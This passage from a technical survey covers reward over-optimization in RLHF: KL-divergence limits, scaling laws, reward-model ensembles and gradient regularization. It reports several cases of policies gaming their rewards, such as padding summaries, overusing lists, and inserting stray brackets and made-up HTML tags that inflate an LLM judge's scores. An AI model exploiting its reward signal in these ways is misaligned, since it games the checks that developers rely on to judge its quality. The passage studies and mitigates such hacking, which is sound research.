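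With Llama 3 as the policy, R2M raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, from 28.4 to 34.5 percent. Updating only the scoring layer, without the policy's hidden states, gave 31.0 percent, and replacing the hidden states in R2M with random noise gave 25.4 percent. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs rose from 72.3 to 78.6 percent, so the hidden states seem to contain useful information about answer quality.

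The labels are the weak point because they come from the reward model's own scores. If the reward model favors padding, the padded summary wins each new pair, and the update strengthens the mistake. R2M's loss also includes a term that widens the score differences within each group of responses. Huang and colleagues reasonably argue that random errors in the scores cancel out on average, but a consistent preference for length wouldn't.

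The R2M experiments started from the same Llama-based reward model that Puri and Prakash later reversed with 1,000 pairs. If R2M started from a reversed copy, it would have no outside source to correct it. In the R2M experiments with Llama 3, answers grew from 1,899 to 2,011 on the benchmark's length measure when trained with R2M, and to 2,186 with ordinary training. R2M also moved the policy further from its starting model than ordinary training did, but the policy still performed better.

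## How well does distance from the starting model track over-optimization?

For a given reward model and training method, KL divergence from the starting model tracks over-optimization well. As the divergence grows, the true reward rises, peaks and falls along a smooth curve. But the peak comes at a different divergence for each reward model and each method, so developers can't rely on a single safe limit.

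Even so, according to Lambert, most RLHF implementations in 2026 penalize divergence from the starting model, and researchers watch it during training partly because a very large value can reveal a bug.

### A prior over text instead of weights

KL divergence from the starting model resembles a complexity measure because PAC-Bayes bounds contain a similar term, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$, where $P$ is a prior over weights. In reward training, the starting model acts as a prior over responses, and weighting it by $e^{r/\beta}$ gives the best policy, much as weighting a prior by the likelihood gives a posterior.

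The mathematics overlaps too. For any function $f$ of the response,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f] \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{f}\big]$$

PAC-Bayes proofs apply this inequality to weights. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) applies it to responses. Suppose the true rewards of the starting model's responses are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $f$ is $t$ times the difference between a response's reward and the starting model's average, then a policy with divergence $K$ can raise the average true reward by at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$. Minimizing this bound over $t$ gives $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, which is about 2.8 standard deviations at 4 nats.

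The same argument applies to the reward model's error, the proxy reward minus the true reward. If these errors are normally distributed around zero on the starting model's responses, the average error for a policy at a divergence of 4 nats is at most 2.8 standard deviations. A small divergence therefore limits how much the proxy can overstate the policy's average true reward, though the actual overstatement may be much smaller than this limit.

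The analogy fails when a policy memorizes. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write a long or a short summary of any post. One trained policy always writes a long one. Another has memorized which length scored higher for each of 500 training posts. Both have a divergence of 0.69 nats per post, but the first rule takes almost no bits to describe and the second takes up to 500. Divergence over text can't distinguish the two policies, so it can't measure prompt overfitting. Divergence over weights has the opposite weakness, because rescaling can change the weights a lot without changing the text.

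PAC-Bayes bounds also divide the divergence by the number of training examples, but the limit on the reward model's error does not. This is consistent with the fact that using more prompts doesn't eliminate over-optimization.

### The gold reward model

Measuring over-optimization with people would take a very large number of judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion weights instead and treated its score as the true reward. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. They set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion weights. The main policy was a 1.2-billion-weight version of GPT-3 that had already learned to follow instructions.

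They optimized against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy writes $n$ responses and the proxy picks the one with the highest score, so no weights change. The usual formula for its divergence from the original policy is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The other way was reinforcement learning with PPO, a standard algorithm, in most runs without a KL penalty. With both methods the true reward first rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the true reward well:

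$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. A higher $\alpha$ means faster improvement at first, and a higher $\beta$ means the improvement fades sooner. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying several on their data, which makes a good fit less impressive. But they chose the best-of-$n$ formula using only values of $n$ up to 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$, or 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails near the start, where its slope is infinite.

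Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for best-of-$n$. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta = 2$, where the true reward has risen by $\alpha^2/4\beta = 1$:

| $d$ | KL divergence | Samples needed | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 nat | 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 nats | 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 nats | 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 nats | 24 million | 0 |

Six samples give three quarters of the possible gain, and 22,000 samples give no more. The reinforcement learning curve falls more gradually after its peak. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1} \approx 2.7$ (7.4 nats) and returns to its starting value at $d \approx 7.4$ (55 nats).

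Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall in true reward. If the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance, a response that scores two points above average on the proxy is on average one point better in true reward. Selecting for a higher proxy reward then raises the true reward half as much on average, but never lowers it. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, such as answers much longer than any in that data.

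### Larger reward models and more data

When Gao and colleagues varied only the size of the reward model, the coefficients for best-of-$n$ changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of weights. For reinforcement learning, they could use the same $\alpha$ for every size, and only $\beta$ fell as the reward model grew. A lower $\beta$ raises the peak and moves it further from the starting model. In the worked example, halving $\beta$ doubles the best possible gain and moves the peak from 4 nats to 16. A KL limit that suits one reward model may therefore stop training against a better one far too early.

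Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion weights gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better. But its true reward peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and true reward was also nearly the same. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Beyond that, more data raised the true reward that a policy could reach. Repeating the same data barely helped. On new pairs, where guessing gives a loss of 0.693, one pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686 and four passes gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

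Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026. If $M$ is the number of comparisons, the largest achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

Their explanation treats the rewards of different responses as independent draws from a bell curve. $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $2M$ draws lies at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log 2M}$ above the average. Once the policy reliably picks the best response in the data, it gains no more reward by moving further from the starting model. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify only about 2.3 nats of additional divergence.

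To test this, they used a gold reward model with 70 billion weights and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion weights on $M$ comparisons, with $M$ ranging from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they recorded the highest true reward that best-of-$n$ reached with up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest proxy size, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 percent of the variation in this peak, $\log M$ explained 99.0 percent, and $M$ explained 57.1 percent, so the evidence for the square root over $\log M$ is weak at that size. It is stronger for the two larger sizes, at least when the labels contain no noise. If the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, increasing $M$ from 600 to 300,000 raises the gain by only 40 percent.

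The theory explains why the true reward stops rising better than it explains why the true reward then falls. It assumes that the proxy makes the best possible use of the comparisons, and with such a proxy the true reward would level off without falling. Aouad and colleagues also didn't train a policy in their experiments. They used best-of-$n$ and also reweighted sampled responses by the exponential of their proxy reward. The reweighting imitates the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

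### The same reward at different distances

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to reach the same true reward, and also more to over-optimize. The divergence of best-of-$n$ grows with the logarithm of the number of samples, while in reinforcement learning without a penalty it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with open models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Their best-of-$n$ runs ended at 8.4 nats, while some of their reinforcement learning runs went past 150, though they calculated the two divergences differently.

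One reason is that a policy can change in ways that don't affect the reward. If a summarizer used to open half its summaries with "This post" and now opens all of them that way, its KL divergence grows by 0.69 nats and the summaries are no better or worse. Some small changes also affect the reward a great deal. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence shouldn't be used to compare optimization methods. When they plotted the true reward against the proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

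Even the formula for the divergence of best-of-$n$ gives only an upper limit. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a policy has only two equally likely responses. Best-of-$n$ can at most make it always pick the better one, so the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. The formula is more accurate for long texts, where the policy rarely writes the same response twice.

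In the original study, Gao and colleagues found that the strength of the KL penalty did not affect the true reward at a given KL divergence. The penalty made the policy stop moving sooner, so it had the same effect as ending training early. It also raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and true reward. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings, and Lambert's textbook states the opposite, that a higher penalty reduces over-optimization at a given divergence. Coste and colleagues prevented over-optimization of a single reward model with a penalty weight of 0.2, but the policy then performed considerably worse.

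Collecting new preferences during training addresses the cause more directly. If developers retrain the reward model $k$ times at equal distances along the way, and each round follows the same curve, Gao and colleagues' formula becomes

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

Going from one round to two adds $0.69\beta d$ to the true reward, and adding the same amount again takes two more rounds. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* likewise reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimization but brings smaller gains each time.

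### Large rewards at almost no distance

The limit of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ assumes that rewards follow a bell curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that the limit disappears if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential.

For example, suppose that errors in the proxy reward cause a fraction $1/t^2$ of the starting model's responses to score above $t$. One response in a million then scores above 1,000, and these responses average 2,000. A policy that writes such responses one time in a hundred raises its average proxy reward by about 20 points, at a divergence of 0.08 nats. Responses that score above a million average two million, so a policy can gain the same 20 points by raising their share from one in a trillion to one in 100,000, at a divergence of 0.00015 nats.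 In both cases, nearly all the policy's responses are the same as before, so the true reward hardly changes. If the scores followed a bell curve instead, a divergence of 0.08 nats would allow a gain of at most 0.4 standard deviations.

Kwa and colleagues prove that with any heavy-tailed proxy reward, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model. They also prove that if the proxy's errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. But they think real errors are probably not independent. For instance, a reward model that overrates padding makes its largest errors on the worst summaries.

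They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found little sign of them. The scores that Starling 7B, one of the two, gave to 16,000 sampled texts roughly followed a bell curve. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to interpret. A search for high-scoring text also found nothing dangerous. A policy that wrote the best text from that search one time in a hundred would diverge from the starting model by about 13 nats and raise the average reward by only 0.026.

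This evidence is limited because both reward models are old and small. The Bradley-Terry loss sets no upper limit on the score of a response that won its only comparison, so newer reward models need their own tests. A reward with a fixed maximum, such as the 1 or 0 from a program that checks answers, can't have heavy tails, although a policy can still exploit the checker.

### Over-optimization without a reward model

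DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its results follow a similar curve. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion weights to summarize forum posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven strengths of the KL penalty for each method and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with human-written ones. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, though a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as the formula.

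With weak penalties, the models often performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model moved furthest from its starting point and began to over-optimize almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO hardly over-optimized. The usual training statistics did not help detect over-optimization, since among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward on preference pairs was clearly related to the win rate.

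Rafailov and colleagues attribute over-optimization to the loss function, which many different policies can minimize. Suppose there are three possible summaries, and the data contains one vote for the first over the second and one for the reverse. If the starting model gives all three the same probability, the DPO loss is lowest for any policy that gives the first two equal probability. One such policy writes each of them half the time. Another almost always writes the third, which nobody has judged. Their KL divergences from the starting model are 0.41 and about 1.1 nats, so in this case distance distinguishes the safer policy from the riskier one even though both have the same loss.

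However, a model that stays close to its starting point can still rely on simple cues. Rafailov and colleagues found that a summary's length explained more of the variation in DPO's implicit reward in smaller models and, at every size, in models that had stayed closer to their starting point. They suspect that a model with little capacity or a tight limit on divergence relies on the simplest feature available. Penalizing length changed the curve but didn't prevent over-optimization.

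### Disagreement between reward models

A second way to gauge over-optimization is to train several reward models on the same preferences and compare their scores. If the scores are similar for ordinary responses but differ for the policy's new ones, at least some of the models must be wrong. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models that differed only in their random seeds and combined their scores in three ways: taking the mean, taking the minimum, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. Suppose a padded summary receives scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7. The mean is 3, so a policy can still exploit the one faulty model. The minimum is 2. The third method gives 1 if the multiplier is 0.5, because the variance is 4.

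Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from a single formula for a cautious reward:

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

Here $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty, and the average is over the possible values of the reward. A very large $\beta$ gives the mean, a very small one gives the minimum, and in between the result is approximately the mean minus the variance divided by $2\beta$. The approximation can be poor when one model's score is far from the others. With $\beta = 1$, the full formula gives the padded summary 2.2 points, while the approximation gives 1, which is lower than any of the five scores.

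Coste and colleagues used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters and, in some runs, flipped a quarter of the labels. In best-of-$n$ sampling, ensembles raised the final true reward by about 30 percent with clean labels and up to 75 percent with noisy ones. Taking the ensemble's minimum score or penalizing its variance prevented over-optimization entirely, but taking the mean didn't when labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty also needed a KL penalty. A KL weight of 0.01 was enough, a twentieth of what a single reward model required, and it didn't noticeably reduce performance.

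Disagreement among the five models also indicated over-optimization. When the policy trained on their mean score with noisy labels, the variance between the models grew about 2.5 times. With the variance penalty, it grew by only about 20 percent.

Results with real human preferences were less impressive. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) compared ensembles whose members shared pretraining with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. In best-of-$n$ summarization, the average win rate over the starting policy was 85.3 percent with a single reward model, 87.3 percent with an ensemble with shared pretraining, and 90 percent with one with separate pretraining. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, so it may have shared some of the ensembles' errors. The reinforcement learning runs showed more over-optimization when scored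 by a judge without that training.

Some exploits worked on the whole ensemble as well as on its individual members. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50 percent, compared with 8 percent in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. When they trained a summarizer for factual accuracy, it learned to write short summaries that left out numbers. Coste and colleagues' simulation was unlikely to reveal this problem, because its simulated annotators made only random mistakes.

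Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much shared errors matter. If $J$ reward models have errors of equal variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their mean error is

$$v = \sigma^2\Big(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\Big)$$

Averaging five models with independent errors reduces the error variance to a fifth. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to three fifths, equivalent to averaging about 1.7 independent models, and adding more models can't raise that equivalent number above 2. In best-of-$n$ sampling with light-tailed errors, the ensemble's score for the chosen response is too high by at most $\sqrt{2v\log n}$ on average, not counting any constant error on a prompt. Since $\log n$ is close to the KL divergence, this bound combines a measure of how hard the policy has optimized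 with a measure, $v$, of how much error there was to exploit.

But nobody can calculate $v$ from the ensemble's scores alone. If all five models overrate padded summaries by one point, their scores are the same as if padded summaries really were one point better. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores can distinguish these cases without further assumptions. A developer needs outside evidence of quality, such as human judgments or a program that checks answers.

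## Does a sharp optimum warn of reward hacking?

A sharp optimum can warn of reward hacking, but only of some kinds. In the most direct test so far, the gradient norm rose as a small policy began to exploit the language model that judged its answers, and penalizing the gradient norm prevented most of the damage. But the norm can also rise when a policy learns something useful, and a policy can exploit a reward from a flat optimum. Local volume, a related measure, did poorly at telling misaligned models from aligned ones.

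### From a flat optimum to an accurate reward

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from an objective that nobody can compute in practice. Ideally, a policy would earn a high proxy reward while staying where the proxy is accurate:

$$\max_{\phi}\; J(\phi) - \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}(\phi)$$

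Here $\phi$ is the policy's weights, $J$ is its average proxy reward, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}$ is the proxy's Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of the policy's own responses. Measuring that loss requires someone to compare those responses, so Ackermann and colleagues replace it with $\|\nabla_\phi J\|^2$, the squared norm of the policy gradient. Penalizing this norm is a known way to steer training toward flat optima, and the rest of their argument connects flat optima to accurate rewards.

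A small change to the weights shifts the policy's responses slightly. If no such change lowers the average reward by much, the reward can't be very steep around the policy's typical response. For a smooth proxy, the slope there is at most

$$G = \frac{\hat L}{D} + \frac{\beta D}{2} + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\|Z\|$$

where $\hat L$ is the largest drop in average reward, $D$ is how far the responses shift, $\beta$ limits how fast the proxy's slope can change (it is unrelated to the KL penalty), and $Z$ is the random variation of responses around the typical one. Now take two responses that are at most $\delta$ apart but whose proxy rewards differ by more than $K$. The share of such pairs is at most $2P(\|Z\| > r)$, with $r = (K/\delta - G)/\beta$.

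For example, let $\beta = D = 1$ and let $Z$ follow a standard normal distribution in one dimension. If the largest drop in reward is 0.5, then $G$ is 1.8, and at most 6 percent of pairs can have a reward difference more than four times the limit on their distance. If the largest drop is 1.5, the upper bound on this share rises to 46 percent.

Next, suppose the true reward is also smooth and changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Two responses that are nearly the same then have nearly the same true reward, so a large difference in proxy reward must be an error. If a share $P$ of the policy's pairs have this problem, the proxy's Bradley-Terry loss exceeds that of the true reward by at least

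$$2\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(L\delta)\big)^2 P$$

With $K = 3$ and $L\delta = 0.1$, people would prefer the better response at most 52.5 percent of the time, while the proxy predicts more than 95 percent. If one pair in ten is like this, the proxy's loss is at least 0.037 nats too high.

The proof supports favoring flat optima more than it supports treating sharp ones as a warning of reward hacking. A flat optimum limits the number of pairs of near-identical responses with very different rewards. But a sharp optimum doesn't prove that such pairs exist, because a small change in the weights may also change the responses a great deal. A proxy reward can also be wrong without any such pairs.

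### Distances between texts

The proof assumes that a response is a point in a continuous space and that the policy adds Gaussian noise with fixed variance to an average response. These assumptions suit a robot controller that chooses how hard to turn a wheel, but not a language model, which picks tokens from a list and produces texts with no obvious distance between them.

Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring the distance between responses by meaning, for example with a language model's hidden representations. Counting changed words wouldn't work, because a single "not" can make a summary false, and the proof doesn't allow the true reward to jump like that between neighboring responses. With a measure based on meaning, a summary with a few stray brackets would be close to the same summary without them, so a sharp rise in reward caused by the brackets would be an error, as the argument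 requires.

The assumption that the true reward is smooth is harder to justify in mathematics, where almost identical reasoning can lead to 72 or 73 and only one answer is right. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the true reward may not be smooth in such tasks. The proof therefore gives a reason to run the experiments, but the argument for language models has to rest on the experimental results.

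### Sharpness and reward errors in summaries

In their first experiments, Ackermann and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges to compare summaries of forum posts. They trained a proxy reward model on its choices, then trained a 1-billion-parameter policy against the proxy. At each checkpoint, they randomly perturbed the policy's weights 32 times and recorded the largest drop in proxy reward. They also had the 8-billion-parameter model label pairs of the policy's current summaries, and measured the proxy's loss on those pairs.

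Training ran in rounds, and each followed the pattern the theory predicts. At the start of a round, the gradient norm spiked and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward leveled off, the gradient norm, the sharpness and the proxy's loss fell together.

However, all three would also fall if the policy's summaries came to receive more similar rewards. Suppose the proxy ranks only half of the pairs correctly, which is no better than guessing. Its average loss is 1.13 if the scores in each pair differ by 2 points, but only 0.70 if they differ by 0.2 points, even though its rankings are no more accurate. The smaller differences also shrink the gradient. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves that the expected gradient for a prompt is close to zero whenever the rewards for the model's responses vary little, whether those rewards are high or low.

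Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, extend this result to the speed of training. They prove that the time a policy needs to gain a given amount of reward grows at least in proportion to $v^{-1/3}$, where $v$ is the average variance of the rewards for the starting policy's responses. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The bound holds however accurate the reward model is, so a flat objective is not in itself evidence of an accurate reward.

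### Moving the reference

The rounds in this experiment came from reference resets, a technique other researchers had introduced for training reasoning models. Every 200 steps, the current policy replaces the starting model as the reference for the KL penalty, and training continues from there. The table shows how often the 8-billion-weight model preferred a policy's summaries to the dataset's reference summaries.

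| Policy | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1B weights | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

The obvious explanation is that resets weaken the penalty. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, each round ideally multiplies a response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. After $k$ rounds the total factor is $e^{kr/\beta}$, the same as for a single round with a penalty of $\beta/k$.

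But a weaker penalty didn't produce the same results. Ackermann and colleagues tried a range of fixed penalties on the smaller Pythia model, and one that fell to $\beta/k$ in round $k$ while the reference stayed fixed. The falling penalty did better than the fixed ones, but resets did better than both. In one comparison, policies trained with resets and with a weaker fixed penalty had similar proxy rewards after 1,200 steps, but the true reward was much higher with resets. So the way a policy is trained affects how well its proxy reward reflects the true reward, even when the formula gives the same best policy.

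Ackermann and colleagues attribute the benefit of resets to flatness. In each round, training continues after the reward has leveled off. The gradient norm falls during this period, so the next round starts where the proxy is more accurate. Longer rounds gave better results, as expected under this explanation. The evidence is indirect, because a reset also ties the policy to a recent version of itself, which may help for reasons other than flatness. With DPO, resets changed win rates by less than two points in either direction.

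### Penalizing the gradient

Gradient regularization aims for flat optima directly. At each step, one computes the gradient of the training loss, $g_1$, moves the weights a small distance $\varepsilon g_1$ uphill, and computes the gradient again to get $g_2$. The update then uses

$$g_1 + \frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon}(g_2 - g_1)$$

If the slope hardly changes over that distance, $g_2$ is close to $g_1$ and the penalty has little effect. Where the slope changes quickly, the extra term is large and pushes the policy toward flatter regions. In the math experiments, Ackermann and colleagues set both $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$ to 0.001, so the formula reduces to $g_2$, the gradient at the disturbed weights. Using $g_2$ alone is almost the same as sharpness-aware minimization, the best-known method for finding flat solutions.

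Computing the second gradient adds little time because it reuses the same responses. On the hardware used in the paper, it lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

They compared gradient regularization with a KL penalty and with reference resets on general instructions. GPT-4.1 nano supplied the preferences and judged the results. For a policy with 3 billion weights, the win rate against reference answers was 59.2 percent with gradient regularization, 52.8 percent with a KL penalty, 49.2 percent with resets and 44.2 percent with none of these. For a policy with 0.5 billion weights, the win rates of the three methods were within two points of each other.

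They repeated the whole process, including reward model training, three times for a 1.5-billion-weight policy. Gradient regularization beat the KL penalty every time, by 1.6 to 3.2 points. Resets beat gradient regularization when the reward model was most accurate, by 42.4 percent to 40.2. This fits the idea that flatness helps most when the proxy has more errors to exploit, though three repetitions are too few to establish a trend. Gradient regularization also worked best with a higher learning rate than the other methods, and higher learning rates tend to give flatter solutions by themselves.

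### When the judge is a language model

The clearest case of reward hacking came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. In one version, a program checked the final answer. In the other, a language model with 1.5 billion weights scored the policy's answer from 1 to 5 for correctness, using the correct answer as a reference. The table shows true accuracy on new problems.

| Training | Program, 0.5B policy | Program, 1.5B policy | Judge, 0.5B policy | Judge, 1.5B policy |
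|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without regularization, the larger policy lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems. Ackermann and colleagues looked at answers from such runs and found that the policy had learned to add excess brackets and made-up HTML tags, which led the judge to give high scores. Gradient regularization kept accuracy at 67.8 percent, eight points lower than with the program. The comparison with the KL penalty is less certain than the table suggests, because the researchers didn't tune either method's strength for these experiments and ran the larger policy only once per setting.

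Even the program could be mildly hacked, because it gave up to 3 points for the right format and only up to 2 for a correct answer. Without regularization, the policy perfected its format but lost accuracy. Gradient regularization made the format slightly worse and the answers more accurate.

The most interesting result for a developer who wants a warning is that the gradient norm rose when accuracy began to collapse in the unregularized run with the smaller policy. The proposed explanation is that the policy had found a sharp peak in the judge's scores, where a few brackets made a large difference to the score.

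A simpler mechanism could produce the same rise. Suppose the policy uses an exploit with probability $p$, the exploit earns 4 points more than an honest answer, and a single weight $w$ controls the probability through $p = \sigma(w)$. The gradient of the average reward is then $4p(1-p)$, which is about 0.04 when the policy uses the exploit 1 percent of the time, 1 at 50 percent, and about 0.04 again at 99 percent. An honest method that earned 4 points more would produce the same gradients. In this toy case, a developer could use the gradient norm to detect that the policy's behavior is changing, but not to tell whether the change is good. A developer who first checked the norm after the exploit had taken over would miss the change, because the gradient would already be small again.

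Sharp optima also occur without a faulty reward or any known hacking. In *Flat-RLVR*, Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-weight model on math problems with checkable answers. Small random changes to the weights raised the loss by 0.4434 after standard training, but by only 0.0598 after training with periodic sharpness-aware minimization. The flatter policy wasn't more accurate on a single attempt (15.2 percent, compared with 15.6). With 256 attempts at each problem, it solved slightly more of them (67.3 percent, compared with 64.8) because its answers were more varied.

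The direction of the gradient may be more informative than its size. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) computed the change to the weights that would make each response more likely, compressed it, and scaled it to a length of one so that only its direction remained. They sorted the responses into two clusters and had a strong language model inspect 16 examples from each to decide which cluster contained the hacking.

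On multiple-choice logic questions, where a policy can earn the reward by guessing, this detector reached an F1 score of around 80 percent, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. A language model that read the reasoning for signs of hacking reached about 40 percent. On math problems with the answer hidden in the prompt, the detector worked before hacking became the dominant behavior, but it got worse once more than 90 percent of responses were hacks. Unlike the gradient norm, the detector requires someone to recognize a few examples of hacking.

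### Easy and hard math problems

Ackermann and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-weight policy on MATH, a set of competition problems, with a program checking its answers. Accuracy rose from 46.3 percent to 54.8 with standard training and to 57.6 with gradient regularization. They then grouped the test problems by how often the starting model solved problems of the same topic and level. The table shows each group's results from step 250 to step 1,000.

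| Starting accuracy of the group | No regularization | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 15.2 → 14.3% | 15.4 → 16.2% |
| 20–40% | 39.0 → 37.6% | 39.8 → 41.8% |
| 40–60% | 57.7 → 56.2% | 57.9 → 58.7% |
| 60–80% | 76.2 → 73.9% | 75.7 → 76.5% |
| Above 80% | 87.0 → 87.9% | 87.9 → 89.2% |

Ackermann and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, in which the policy collects reward from easy questions and neglects hard ones. Only the easiest group improved without regularization, which fits that interpretation, but the largest drop was in the next easiest group rather than the hardest. It is also debatable whether this is hacking. Apart from a small bonus for laying out the steps, the policy earned its reward by getting answers right, so the reward had little error to exploit. If accuracy on the training problems kept rising while accuracy on most new ones fell, prompt overfitting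 would be a better name. Gradient regularization helped every group, though by two points at most after step 250.

### Disturbing the image or the reward model

Image generators offer a cleaner test of the theory, because images have a natural distance. A change of a few barely visible pixels shouldn't affect how much people like a picture, so a reward that reacts strongly to it must be wrong. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, define reward sharpness accordingly, as the largest drop in reward that a small change to the image can cause:

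$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[r(x) - \min_{\|\epsilon\| < \rho} r(x+\epsilon)\Big]$$

They tracked this number while training Stable Diffusion, an image generator, against a learned reward called HPSv2. They judged true quality by two other learned scores, PickScore and ImageReward. During training, sharper rewards coincided with lower quality (correlations of −0.802 and −0.669). A single run can easily produce such correlations, since any two numbers that drift steadily during training will be correlated.

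Kim and Sim's remedy gives stronger evidence. It computes the reward after slightly changing both the image and the generator's weights in the direction that lowers the reward most, so the generator gains little from fragile details. With one standard training method, the training score rose from 23.57 to 24.93 while PickScore fell from 20.55 to 20.21, a mild case of over-optimization. With the remedy, the training score reached 32.02 and PickScore 21.53. The training score also rose much more with the remedy, so part of the benefit may come from better optimization rather than less hacking. Kim and Sim also ran a study with 17 human judges, which they consider too small to settle the matter.

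For text, one can avoid the missing distance by disturbing the reward model's weights instead. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that a response becomes more likely if its reward is above the average for its prompt and less likely if it is below. They calculate how far the weights of the reward model's last layer would have to move to reverse that decision for response $j$:

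$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j - \bar h\|}$$

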